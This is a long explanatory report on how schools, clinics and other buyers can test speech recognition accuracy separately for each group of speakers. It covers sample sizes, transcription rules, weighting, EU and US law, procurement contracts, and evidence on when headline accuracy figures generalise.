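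These habits can hide the problem from developers. A person who puts on a "white voice" gets a better transcript, and one who stops using a product no longer supplies recordings. A company that measured accuracy on its users' commands would be testing a mix of standard speakers and people imitating them. Willing volunteers should be easier to find than the licensing problems with children's speech might suggest. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% of respondents said they would give voice samples to improve recognition, and 6.6% refused.

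## How to test an accuracy claim against the people a system will serve

Developers seldom publish error rates for particular groups of speakers, so a school or clinic that wants to know how well a recognizer will work for its own speakers usually has to test it itself. The test uses disaggregated evaluation, which reports accuracy separately for each group instead of as one average. The school or clinic describes who will speak and what they will be doing, records a sample of those speakers with their consent, and agrees on transcription rules with them. It then measures the recognizer's error rate for each group, weights the results by how much each group will speak, sets a maximum error rate for the worst-served group, and repeats the test whenever the model changes.

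### Describing and recording the speakers

Tay and colleagues built their benchmark around three questions that a buyer can also ask: where people speak, who they are, and what kind of speech they produce. A primary school that wants software to transcribe pupils' spoken answers might specify noisy classrooms with tablet microphones, children aged 5 to 11 (a third of whom speak another language at home), and replies of one to ten words.

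The description has to be this specific partly because error rates can depend on combinations of traits, which a simple list of groups would miss. Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested a Dutch recognizer on people of different ages and regions reading aloud. Among readers over 65, the WER ranged from 17.0% in the north of the Netherlands to 35.7% in the south, while among children it varied by only 5 points between regions. The researchers think older people have stronger regional accents. Their recognizer was an older design with separate acoustic and language models, so the error rates are out of date, but a tester who looked only at region or only at age could easily miss a gap like this in any system.

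The school then records a sample of pupils on the tablets and in the rooms where they will use the software. Parents have to consent, and need to know who will hear the recordings and when the school will delete them. It helps to include people who don't already use voice technology and to ask everyone to talk as they normally do, because many of the dialect speakers Liang and Wassink surveyed had given up on the technology or changed their speech for it.

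The developer should not be able to train on the test recordings. Most of the Switchboard test speakers used for the human parity claims also appeared in the training data, which made the test easier. Mei and colleagues opted out of data collection at all six services they audited to keep their recordings out of training.

### Agreeing on what counts as correct

Suppose a child says "I w- I want the um the red ball". One recognizer outputs "I want the red ball", and another outputs "I w- I want the um the bed ball". The table shows each recognizer's WER in percent, first against a verbatim reference transcript of nine items, and then after rules remove "um", broken-off words and repetitions from all the transcripts, leaving five words in the reference.

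| Output | Verbatim scoring | Cleaned scoring |
|---|---|---|
| I want the red ball | 44 | 0 |
| I w- I want the um the bed ball | 11 | 20 |

The rules for cleaning transcripts can change which recognizer looks better. For speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, Mei and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper was significantly more accurate than Amazon's service when they cleaned the transcripts very little, but significantly less accurate when they cleaned them thoroughly.

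They therefore asked people with aphasia which version they wanted. All six who answered chose the most thoroughly cleaned one and agreed that it best reflected what they had meant to say. Some could see a use for less cleaned transcripts in speech therapy, where repetitions are a record of progress. Other speakers may want a verbatim transcript for everyday use. Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, write in *J-j-j-just Stutter* that a verbatim transcript gives people who stutter control over how their speech is represented. One of them transcribed about 2,600 short clips in a verbatim and a cleaned version, and corrected the labels on 653 of them, a quarter, mainly because the original annotators had confused stuttering with ordinary hesitation.

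Six people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia, but a buyer can repeat the exercise with its own speakers before scoring anything. The school in the example might need two sets of transcription rules. A reading test requires verbatim transcripts because the teacher wants to see the child's mistakes, while notes from a discussion can leave out every "um". Both sets should keep dialect grammar such as "he a pastor" as the speaker said it.

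Transcribers also have to apply the rules the same way to every speaker. One of the researchers in Feng and colleagues' study noticed that the transcribers of the Dutch recordings tended to correct children's slips but wrote down non-native adults' speech word for word, including restarts. That would make the recognizer look worse on the adults than it was. The researchers didn't measure the effect.

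People can also find it harder to transcribe speakers whom software misrecognizes. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, a study of Amazon's voice assistant, three people independently transcribed each command. All three transcripts differed for 26.2% of commands from the ZIP codes where the recognizer did worst and for 16.9% of the rest. If two people agreed, Amazon used their version. Otherwise, a fourth person listened and decided. A smaller tester can use two independent transcribers, at least one of whom knows the dialect or works with children, and report their disagreement rate alongside the error rates.

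### Why speakers are the unit, not utterances

A thousand recordings of ten children cover only ten voices. If the recognizer has trouble with one child's voice, it will probably get many of that child's sentences wrong, so those sentences are not independent evidence.

Error rates can vary widely between individual speakers. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports results for 13 people who each spoke for about five minutes. CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, had an average WER of 9.88% on them. Nine speakers had a WER between 6% and 8.5%, but the full range was 3.06% to 32.39%. If the study had not recruited the person with the highest rate, the average would have been about 8%.

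*Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) shows how much this affects the reported uncertainty. The ordinary bootstrap draws utterances at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the result. It repeats this process many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the uncertainty. The blockwise version draws whole speakers or whole conversations and keeps all of their utterances together.

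Liu and Peng simulated a test of 3,000 utterances in which one system was truly half a point better than another. When the errors in each block of 30 utterances were strongly correlated, the ordinary 95% range contained the true difference in only 41.2% of 1,000 simulations, while the blockwise range contained it in 95.9%. On two real collections, the blockwise ranges were about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as the ordinary ones. The improvement they were testing, 1.5 to 1.8 points, was still clearly above zero in both, so the correction doesn't always change the conclusion. It matters most when the difference or the number of speakers is small.

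A group's WER should also not depend on which speakers talked most. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating an error rate for each speaker and then averaging those rates across the group.

Another method is a statistical model with a separate term for each speaker, which *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) proposes. If speaker i says N words in an utterance, the expected number of errors λ is given by

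log λ = log N + μ_g + r_i,

where μ_g is the same for everyone in group g and r_i describes how much harder or easier this speaker is than the rest of the group. The model assumes that the r_i follow a bell curve around zero. The ratio of two groups' error rates is then exp(μ_a − μ_b), and the uncertainty in that ratio takes account of the differences between individuals.

### How many speakers a test needs

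If the speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of σ and the test includes n speakers, the 95% range around the group's average is roughly

± 1.96 × σ / √n.

Herron and colleagues consider 15 percentage points a reasonable value for σ, based on their analysis of the 593 speakers in Fair-Speech. With 20 speakers, the range is 1.96 × 15 / √20, or about ±6.6 points. With 100 speakers, it is about ±2.9 points.

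Testing more speech from the same people barely makes a WER estimate more precise. Suppose 20 speakers have true WERs that average about 25% but differ from person to person. If each says 100 words, the range around the estimated average is about ±6.8 points, partly because of chance noise in each speaker's measured rate. With 1,000 words each, which takes ten times as much transcription, the range shrinks only to ±6.6 points because the differences between people remain.

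Comparing two groups takes more speakers than measuring one. Herron and colleagues give the number needed in each group as

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²,

where δ is the gap to detect, z_α depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm and z_β on the risk of missing a real gap. For a gap of 10 points, a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the gap, they arrive at about 35 speakers per group. The table applies the same formula to other sample sizes.

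| Speakers per group | 95% range for one group (points) | Smallest gap between two groups that the test will usually detect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±9.3 | 18.8 |
| 20 | ±6.6 | 13.3 |
| 35 | ±5.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | ±2.9 | 5.9 |
| 400 | ±1.5 | 3.0 |

For the smallest samples, the uncertainty is slightly larger than the table shows, because the tester also has to estimate σ. A σ of 15 may not suit every group, since error rates usually vary less between people the recognizer transcribes well. A tester can replace 15 with the standard deviation of its own results.

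Many published comparisons fall short of these numbers. The Washington State study had four speakers per ethnic group and L2-ARCTIC has four per first language, which is enough to reliably detect only very large gaps. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) warns that with few test speakers, a range calculated from utterances mainly describes uncertainty about those utterances. Such a range can be narrow and still reveal little about other speakers of the dialect.

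### Separating a group from its circumstances

Error rates can differ between groups for reasons other than group membership. Herron and colleagues found that men in Fair-Speech had about twice the WER of women, a much larger gap than in similar studies, and that speakers aged 31 to 45 had the highest WER of any age group. Voices change little in middle age, so the age result suggested that the groups differed in other ways.

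When the comparison was limited to speakers who matched on all the other recorded characteristics, such as ethnicity and first language, the differences by age and gender largely disappeared. The men in the collection were far more likely than the women to be African American, which probably explains part of the original gap between men and women. In the three models tested, Black native speakers of English still had a higher word error rate than every other group.

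If the school's sample of pupils who speak Spanish at home is younger than its sample of those who speak English, a difference in accuracy between the groups could reflect age. Recruiting pupils of similar ages for both groups prevents this more reliably than adjusting the numbers later. But a buyer should not adjust for differences that will exist in real use. If one school has noisier classrooms than another, its pupils will get worse transcripts even if their speech is no harder to recognize.

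### Weighting the groups by how much they will speak

Once each group has an error rate, the buyer can calculate the average to expect from its own mix of speakers:

expected WER = Σ_g w_g × WER_g,

where w_g is group g's share of the words and WER_g is its word error rate. This is called reweighting, and it corrects for subpopulation shift. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recognizer has a WER of 4% on adults and 25% on children. In a test set where children say 2% of the words, the average is 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 25%, or 4.42%. In a school product where children say 80% of the words, it is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 25%, or 20.8%.

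Each group's WER is weighted by its share of the words, not its share of the speakers. In a recorded lesson with 25 pupils and one teacher, children are 96% of the speakers, but the teacher may do 70% of the talking. If WER is 4% for the teacher and 25% for the children, the expected WER for the lesson is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 25%, or 10.3%. WER on the children's speech is still 25%, so the lower average doesn't help anyone who wants to read what the pupils said.

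Reweighting also changes the uncertainty. If the 25% error rate for children comes from a sample of 20 children, it has a range of ±6.6 points. In the test set, where children make up 2%, this adds only ±0.1 points to the average, so the average looks precise. In the school product it adds ±5.3 points, so the expected 20.8% could be anywhere from about 15% to 26%.

A buyer who doesn't know the future mix can calculate the average WER for a range of mixes. With these figures, the average is 4% plus 21 points times the children's share of the words, so it stays within 10% only if children say less than 29% of the words. The calculation assumes that each group's WER in the test will hold in practice. If the children read sentences in a quiet office for the test but shout answers in a classroom when they use the system, weighting can't correct for the difference.

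### A limit for the worst-served group

Even when the average error rate is acceptable, one group's transcripts can be useless, so the buyer also needs a maximum error rate that applies to every group. The right maximum depends on how the transcripts will be used. A school could set its limit by having people transcribe a sample of recordings and checking how often the software's transcripts would have led to different grades than the human ones. Ezema and colleagues' study of tutors used this kind of comparison.

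Applying the limit to the top of the range is safer than applying it to the measured average. If the limit is 15% and the measured WER for children is 12%, a test with 20 children gives a range of about 5% to 19%, so the true WER could be above the limit. With 100 children and the same 12%, the range is about 9% to 14.9%, and the system just passes. This gives vendors a reason to support larger tests. If the limit applied to the measured average, a system that should fail would be more likely to pass a small test by luck.

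The buyer should also look at individual speakers, including those with extreme error rates. Herron and colleagues suggest excluding these speakers because their rates may reflect something personal and not the group. That makes sense for a researcher describing a group's typical experience from a small sample, but it is the wrong choice for a school, where a child with a WER of 80% will still have to use the software. To cover such children, the buyer could set a second limit, such as no more than one child in 20 with a WER above 50%. Koenecke and colleagues counted transcripts above the same threshold in their 2020 audit.

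### Six services tested on people with aphasia

Mei and colleagues did a thorough test of this kind, and their results show how much a simpler one would miss. They ran interviews from AphasiaBank through the speech recognition services of Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI. The interviews were with 321 people who have aphasia and 216 who don't, all adults whose first language was English.

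All six services had significantly higher word error rates (WERs) for speakers with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI was the most accurate, with a WER of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the others. Microsoft was the least accurate, with 17% and 9%. The result held in a smaller sample where the two groups were similar in age, education, ethnicity and background noise.

A standard audit would stop there. The researchers describe three common pitfalls of such audits: using only one method of text normalization, comparing only broad groups, and reporting only one measure of error. The example of Whisper and Amazon shows the effect of normalization. The table of average WER across the six services for each type of aphasia shows why comparing only broad groups is a problem.

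| Group | Speakers | Average WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No aphasia | 216 | 7 |
| Anomic (mild, fluent) | 98 | 11.7 |
| Conduction | 32 | 15.9 |
| Wernicke's | 19 | 17.8 |
| Broca's | 89 | 21.5 |
| Global (most severe) | 12 | 30.5 |

The WER for people with global aphasia was more than four times that of people without aphasia, and the best choice of service also changed. Whisper ranked third of the six services for accuracy on anomic aphasia and last on global aphasia. The global group has only 12 speakers, so its exact WER is uncertain, but WER rose steadily with severity, and chance is unlikely to explain that.

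Word error rate can't distinguish an invented sentence from a string of ordinary mistakes. The researchers checked suspicious transcripts by hand and confirmed 56 hallucinations, all from Whisper, including 53 in recordings of people with aphasia. They reviewed only some of the transcripts this way, so the true number is probably higher.

The paper appeared in June 2026, but its transcripts date from the first half of October 2023, and Google has since released two newer generations of the model the researchers tested. The error rates therefore describe the services as they were in 2023. Someone choosing a service now can reuse the audit's method but should not rely on its ranking.

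### Testing again after an update

A new version of a system can improve on average but get worse at something a particular group needs. Sridhar and Wu compared the second and third large versions of Whisper on stuttered speech. The WER against cleaned transcripts fell from 48.9% to 42.0%, and the share of stuttered clips with hallucinations fell from 14% to 2.9%. But the newer version was worse at transcribing repeated words as spoken, which would make it less accurate for a speech therapist who counts repetitions.

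Retesting a new version on the same recordings takes little work, since the reference transcripts already exist. It can also detect smaller changes than a test on new speakers, because comparing each speaker's results across versions removes the large differences between people. If the change in WER from one version to the next has a standard deviation of 5 points across speakers, 20 speakers are enough to estimate the average change to within about 2.2 points.

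Online services can change without the user doing anything, so each test should record the date and the model version. Mei and colleagues ran both groups' recordings through each service on the same day, so that an update between runs could not be mistaken for a gap between groups. Between tests, a drop in average confidence scores can be an early, though unreliable, sign of trouble. The school should also add new speakers to the test from time to time, because its pupils change.

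### Costs and limits

Careful transcription is probably the largest expense. Recording ten minutes of speech from each of 35 speakers produces nearly six hours of audio per group. The transcribers in IBM's 2017 study needed 12 to 14 minutes for each minute of audio. At that rate, transcribing one group's speech takes about 76 hours, or about 150 hours for two independent transcripts.

Children's recordings also need protection, since a voice can identify a child. Fair-Speech has no child speakers, and Herron and colleagues note that children were deliberately excluded from another collection. A school can reduce the risk by testing software that runs on its own computers, but it can't test an online service without sending the recordings to the company. Group labels raise similar problems. Herron and colleagues write that some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities, and they cite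 a French law of 1978.

Sometimes developers can't know in advance who their users will be, as with the dialects of callers to a public phone line. Amazon's researchers tried to find badly served speakers without any labels. Software sorted speakers into 50 clusters by how their voices sounded, and the researchers picked the 10% of clusters with the lowest average confidence. The WER for these speakers was 65% higher than for the rest. Grouping people by the census data for their ZIP code gave a 42% gap and covered less than 1% of the data, although the 65% and 42% gaps come from different datasets. Clusters can show that a problem exists, but someone still has to listen to the recordings to find out what the speakers have in common.

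Dividing speakers into finer groups describes them better but leaves fewer people in each group. Three age bands, two genders and four language backgrounds make 24 groups, so testing 35 speakers in each would take 840 speakers. More comparisons also make it more likely that a gap will appear by luck. If there were no real differences and each of 24 independent comparisons had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 71%.

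*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for this problem. For each gap, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 5%/24, the second smallest with 2 × 5%/24, and so on, then counts as real every gap up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps at or below 5%. A small buyer will usually do better to choose two or three groups in advance, based on who is most likely to get bad transcripts and who would suffer most from them.

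### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules on reporting accuracy, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in employment and education. *Article 13* requires the company that provides such a system to give the organizations using it instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics behind it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also cover, "when appropriate", how the system performs on the specific people or groups it is meant for.

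Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires test data with appropriate statistical properties for the people the system is meant for, according to CMS's *EU AI Act Questions and Answers*. Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*), which is a reason to retest it after updates.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could make it easier to collect the group labels needed for a disaggregated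 test.

Even after 2027, the rules will set no maximum error rate, and a company will be able to argue that group results were not "appropriate" in its case. The instructions go to the school or employer, not to the pupil or job candidate whose words the system transcribes. A transcription service sold for general use may also fall outside the high-risk categories, even if some customers use its transcripts to judge people.

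### False accuracy claims in the United States

In the United States, the main tool is the general law against deceptive advertising, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Its case against Workado closely resembles the problem with speech recognizers. Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The alleged reason, according to a Federal Register notice (2025), is that the developers had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify academic writing, but customers submitted marketing text.

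The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company needs that evidence each time it repeats a claim, as CyberScoop reports, so an old test may not support a new advertisement. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring writes that the standards for such evidence are still developing, and expects them to involve information about how the company trained and tested the model.

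An earlier order bars IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, from misrepresenting how its product's performance compares across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and from claiming a lack of bias without reliable evidence. The FTC approved that order unanimously in January 2025, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*. The agency was still acting on AI marketing in August 2026, when it finalized orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 over an "Active Listening" advertising service that they allegedly did not provide as described.

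None of these cases involved speech recognition accuracy, but a developer who says a recognizer works "across accents" without having tested it on them is taking a similar risk. The approach leaves a large gap, though, because it applies only to what companies claim. A developer who publishes a correct average for read sentences and never mentions children has probably deceived nobody.

The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. That objection is weaker for transcripts, because anyone with the recording can check what the speaker said.

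### Writing the test into a contract

Buyers can demand evidence of accuracy without waiting for a regulator. A school district can refuse to sign unless the vendor provides error rates for children of the relevant ages, with the number of speakers behind each rate, or lets the district run its own test first. The contract can name the model version, set a maximum WER for each group, and forbid the vendor to train on the test recordings. It can also require the vendor to give notice of any update and keep the old version available until the district has retested. The vendor has little reason to care about the result unless the district can cancel or get a refund when the WER for any group exceeds the limit.

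Large customers can insist on such terms more easily than a single school can. Smaller customers can work together, which also improves the test. Five districts that each record 20 children under the same rules would have a sample of 100, which cuts the uncertainty from about 6.6 points to 2.9 for the same work per district. A district whose children speak a different dialect from the rest still needs to look at its own 20 separately.

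## Whether speech recognition is a warning about other accuracy claims

A school can test a recognizer on its own pupils because anyone who listens to a recording can write down what the child said. Buyers of other AI systems, such as software that predicts illness or answers questions, often have only the developer's accuracy figure. The record of speech recognition is a reason to distrust such figures if this argument holds:

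1. An accuracy score describes only the data on which the developer measured it.
2. Errors concentrate on people and inputs that are rare in the training data.
3. The same people and inputs are rare in the test data, because developers fill both sets from whatever is easiest to collect.
4. The score therefore doesn't reveal the errors.
5. Developers build and score other AI systems the same way, so those scores hide similar errors.

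An accuracy score describes only the data it was measured on. That limit would matter little if accuracy on one kind of data reliably predicted accuracy on another.

### Accuracy on the line

For images, a model's accuracy on data like its training data often predicts its accuracy on data that differs in some way. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on both kinds of data. They trained 1,060 of these to sort small photographs into ten categories, then retested them on new photographs that other people had collected by the same method. A straight line relating accuracy on the old photographs to accuracy on the new ones accounted for 99.5% of the variation between models. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

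The line is straight only after a transformation. It has the form

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, and a and b depend on the two datasets. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues used a slope of 0.7 with no offset. Models with 90%, 95% and 99% accuracy on familiar data would then have about 82%, 88% and 95% on the new data. The best model is still the best, but it makes five times as many errors on the new data as on the familiar data, while the worst makes not quite twice as many.

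Accents show a similar pattern. With a larger Whisper model, the gap for second-language speakers shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio. So even where the linear trend holds, a headline score is a good way to choose between systems but a poor estimate of how many errors they will make on a new group.

Language models that do better on familiar text also tend to do better on unfamiliar text. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats this link as trivial and removes it statistically before comparing results on different kinds of unfamiliar text.

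The evidence for speech is weaker. Tay and colleagues tested seven systems and found a rank correlation of about −0.3 between error rates on English accents and on English-speaking children, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Seven systems are too few to distinguish this from zero, but the result provides no support for choosing a recognizer for children by its results on adults.

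### When a better score goes with worse results

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one, models that judged whether a slide of breast tissue contained a tumor were tested on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one.

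The ranking of models can even reverse on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, explain that this happens when a pattern that helps on the familiar data is misleading on the new data. In speech recognition, a decoder may learn that "he" is nearly always followed by a verb. The more it relies on this, the fewer errors it makes on standard English and the more it makes on sentences such as "he a pastor".

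Teney and colleagues found reversals in the tissue data and, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these reversals partly because they compared only finished models, not the same model at different stages of training. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on familiar data can therefore discard the one that would have worked best on unfamiliar data.

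A pattern that holds on average can also reverse within a large part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, using images from four collections, and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data had a correlation of 0.86. An algorithm that searched for the new images with the lowest correlation picked out 55,000 of them, or 77%. On those images the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse.

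The remaining 23% of images can outweigh this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weaker model gets 80% of the large subset and 50% of the rest right, while a stronger model gets 78% of the large subset and 80% of the rest right. Their averages are 73% and 78%, so the stronger model looks better even though it is worse on three-quarters of the patients.

An algorithm that searches for a reversal is likely to find something, so the researchers checked the result. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong. The researchers also confirmed the reversal on models that the algorithm hadn't used in its search. However, general-purpose models that handle both images and text showed no reversal. Their correlation on the X-ray subset was 0.94, although they may have seen these public images in training.

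In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, says that the model with the best average performance could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. Her claim goes further than the results. The percentages are the sizes of the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3, which is a weak tendency across many models and doesn't mean the top model came last.

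Wrong labels in the training data can also cause a reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the correlation turned negative when researchers added many wrong labels and trained models until they reproduced every one, but it stayed positive when training stopped early. Speech developers now train on millions of hours of audio with machine-generated transcripts, which contain errors. It is unclear whether their models fit those errors closely enough to cause a reversal.

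### Rare speakers and out-of-distribution speakers

Some results, such as Qwen2-Audio's lead on Chinese speakers, fit the claim that errors concentrate where training data are scarce. But all seven systems did better on English-speaking adults over 50 than their average on a standard test, even though Tay and colleagues describe speech collections as dominated by working-age adults. Systems can apparently transcribe a group well even if it is rare in the training data, as long as its speech resembles that of a common group.

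Children's speech may be rare in a model's training data or out-of-distribution, depending on what the data contain. As a guess, suppose children supplied 0.1% of the 680,000 hours used to train the second large Whisper model. That would be 680 hours, more than twice the total in the three main English collections of child speech. The model would have learned from children, but they would have had little influence on the average error that training minimizes. The developer could increase their influence without new recordings by sampling those hours more often or by minimizing the error of the worst-served group.

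Those 680 hours may include nothing like a five-year-old saying one word into a classroom tablet. If so, the developer has no such recordings to give extra weight to, and needs either new ones or a system that withholds its output when it is unsure.

Whisper's results suggest that both problems exist. Training on a few hours of Dutch child speech cut its error rate on children reading in a quiet room by about two-thirds, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed. No recognizer in the same study came close to that accuracy on beginning readers saying single words in noise. Outsiders can't settle the question because developers seldom publish the ages of the speakers in their training data.

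The distinction also affects whether a rising average helps the group. For *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), Liang, Mao and colleagues trained 500 models on each of several image datasets, in which typically 90% of the examples came from a majority group and 10% from a minority. When the minority was merely rare, its accuracy rose with the majority's along a slightly curved line. When the training data also contained a misleading pattern, such as cats appearing mostly indoors, the curve bent sharply, and in some ranges the minority's accuracy consistently fell as the majority's rose.

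Better average accuracy may improve recognition of children's voices more than recognition of African American English (AAE) grammar. Children's voices are probably just rare in the training data, whereas AAE grammar conflicts with what the decoder has learned. This is a guess by analogy with image models, and children's grammar can also conflict with what the decoder has learned.

Misleading patterns also cause errors in software that estimates accuracy on new data without human labels. Liang and colleagues found that methods based on how often models agree overestimated accuracy when such patterns were present. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current estimation methods fail on groups with a strong misleading pattern but work on groups without one. A buyer who used these methods instead of transcribing recordings by hand would therefore get the least reliable estimates for the groups most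 at risk.

### Speech that is harder for everyone

Some errors may come from speech that is hard for any listener, and more training data can't recover a word that the recording doesn't contain. People transcribed WildASR far better overall than the software did, but trained annotators often disagree about which sounds a young child made. In the image experiments, by contrast, people did about equally well on the old and new photographs, so the new ones were harder only for machines.

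If children's speech is partly ambiguous, developers deserve less blame for the errors and cannot eliminate them all. The school still has the same problem, because average accuracy measured on adults reading aloud leaves out difficult speech as well as rare speech.

Most headline accuracy figures come from tests that leave out the same people as the training data, as Metzger and colleagues' count showed for accents. But some shared tests score children and dialects separately.

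### Faces and written dialect

Face analysis had the same problem. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries through three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

In a 2019 follow-up, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that newer versions of the three systems had error rates of 1.5%, 4.1% and 17.0% on darker-skinned women. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The quick improvement suggests that the faces were not inherently hard to classify, and that publishing results for each group gave companies a reason to act. Liang and colleagues cite a similar gap in medical imaging. In a 2021 study, a standard accuracy measure for software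 that detects malignant skin lesions was 10% to 15% lower on dark skin than on light skin.

Language models are more closely related to speech recognizers, since many recognizers now use one as a decoder. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software that applies grammar rules to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English. They left the answers unchanged and gave both versions to three models. The table shows accuracy in percent for standard English and AAE on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The last column shows, of the questions each model got right in standard English, how many it got wrong in AAE.

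| Model | Standard English | AAE | Correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1 | 34.2 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 59.5 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5 | 69.2 | 7.7 |

Pan and colleagues emphasize the correct answers that models lost, and their abstract reports reductions of up to 20%. This measure counts only changes for the worse, and a model that is partly guessing will change some answers whenever the wording changes. Gemma lost about 5 points' worth of correct answers but gained as many on questions it had got wrong, so its overall accuracy didn't fall. The other two models' overall drop of about 2 points is a better estimate of the harm. That drop is small beside the gaps in speech recognition, although the two kinds of error aren't directly comparable.

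Leaving out "is" or "are" raised error rates in speech recognition, and it was also one of three grammar rules that each accounted for at least 45% of the accuracy lost on the questions it affected.

Using grammar rules to rewrite prompts in African American English (AAE) probably understates how much language models struggle with the dialect, as computer-generated children's voices understated the problem for Whisper. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) uses 1,216 pairs of reasoning prompts with AAE versions written by people, and attributes the models' difficulties partly to conversational habits that grammar rules can't imitate.

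*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) pairs 17,479 real tweets in African American English (AAE) with standard English versions written by a Google model. Six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labeled the sentiment of each version as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the two labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs. Changes in meaning during translation could explain some of these differences. Three native AAE speakers checked whether the meaning matched in 2,000 examples, and their judgments agreed 91.3% of the time. Different labels show that a model is inconsistent, but not which label is wrong.

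The models also tended to continue AAE text in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A speech recognizer makes a similar substitution when it transcribes "he a pastor" as "he's a pastor".

All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The evidence shows that dialect can affect text models, but not how large the effect is in the most capable ones.

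### A sepsis model in four health systems

In one medical case, the developer's figure held up. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The usual accuracy measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first version produced values from 0.47 to 0.83.

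*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The table shows the results for each system, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis (%) | Sepsis cases left out of the test (%) |
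|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 | 30.1 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26 | 15.4 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25 | 9.8 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20 | 20.0 |

The AUROC matched or exceeded Epic's range almost everywhere, and the researchers found no major gaps by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by different rates of sepsis. So a vendor's score can be a fair guide, and a model doesn't always perform badly when it moves between hospitals. But every site had first fine-tuned the model on its own patients, so the study can't show how well the original model would have worked without that tuning.

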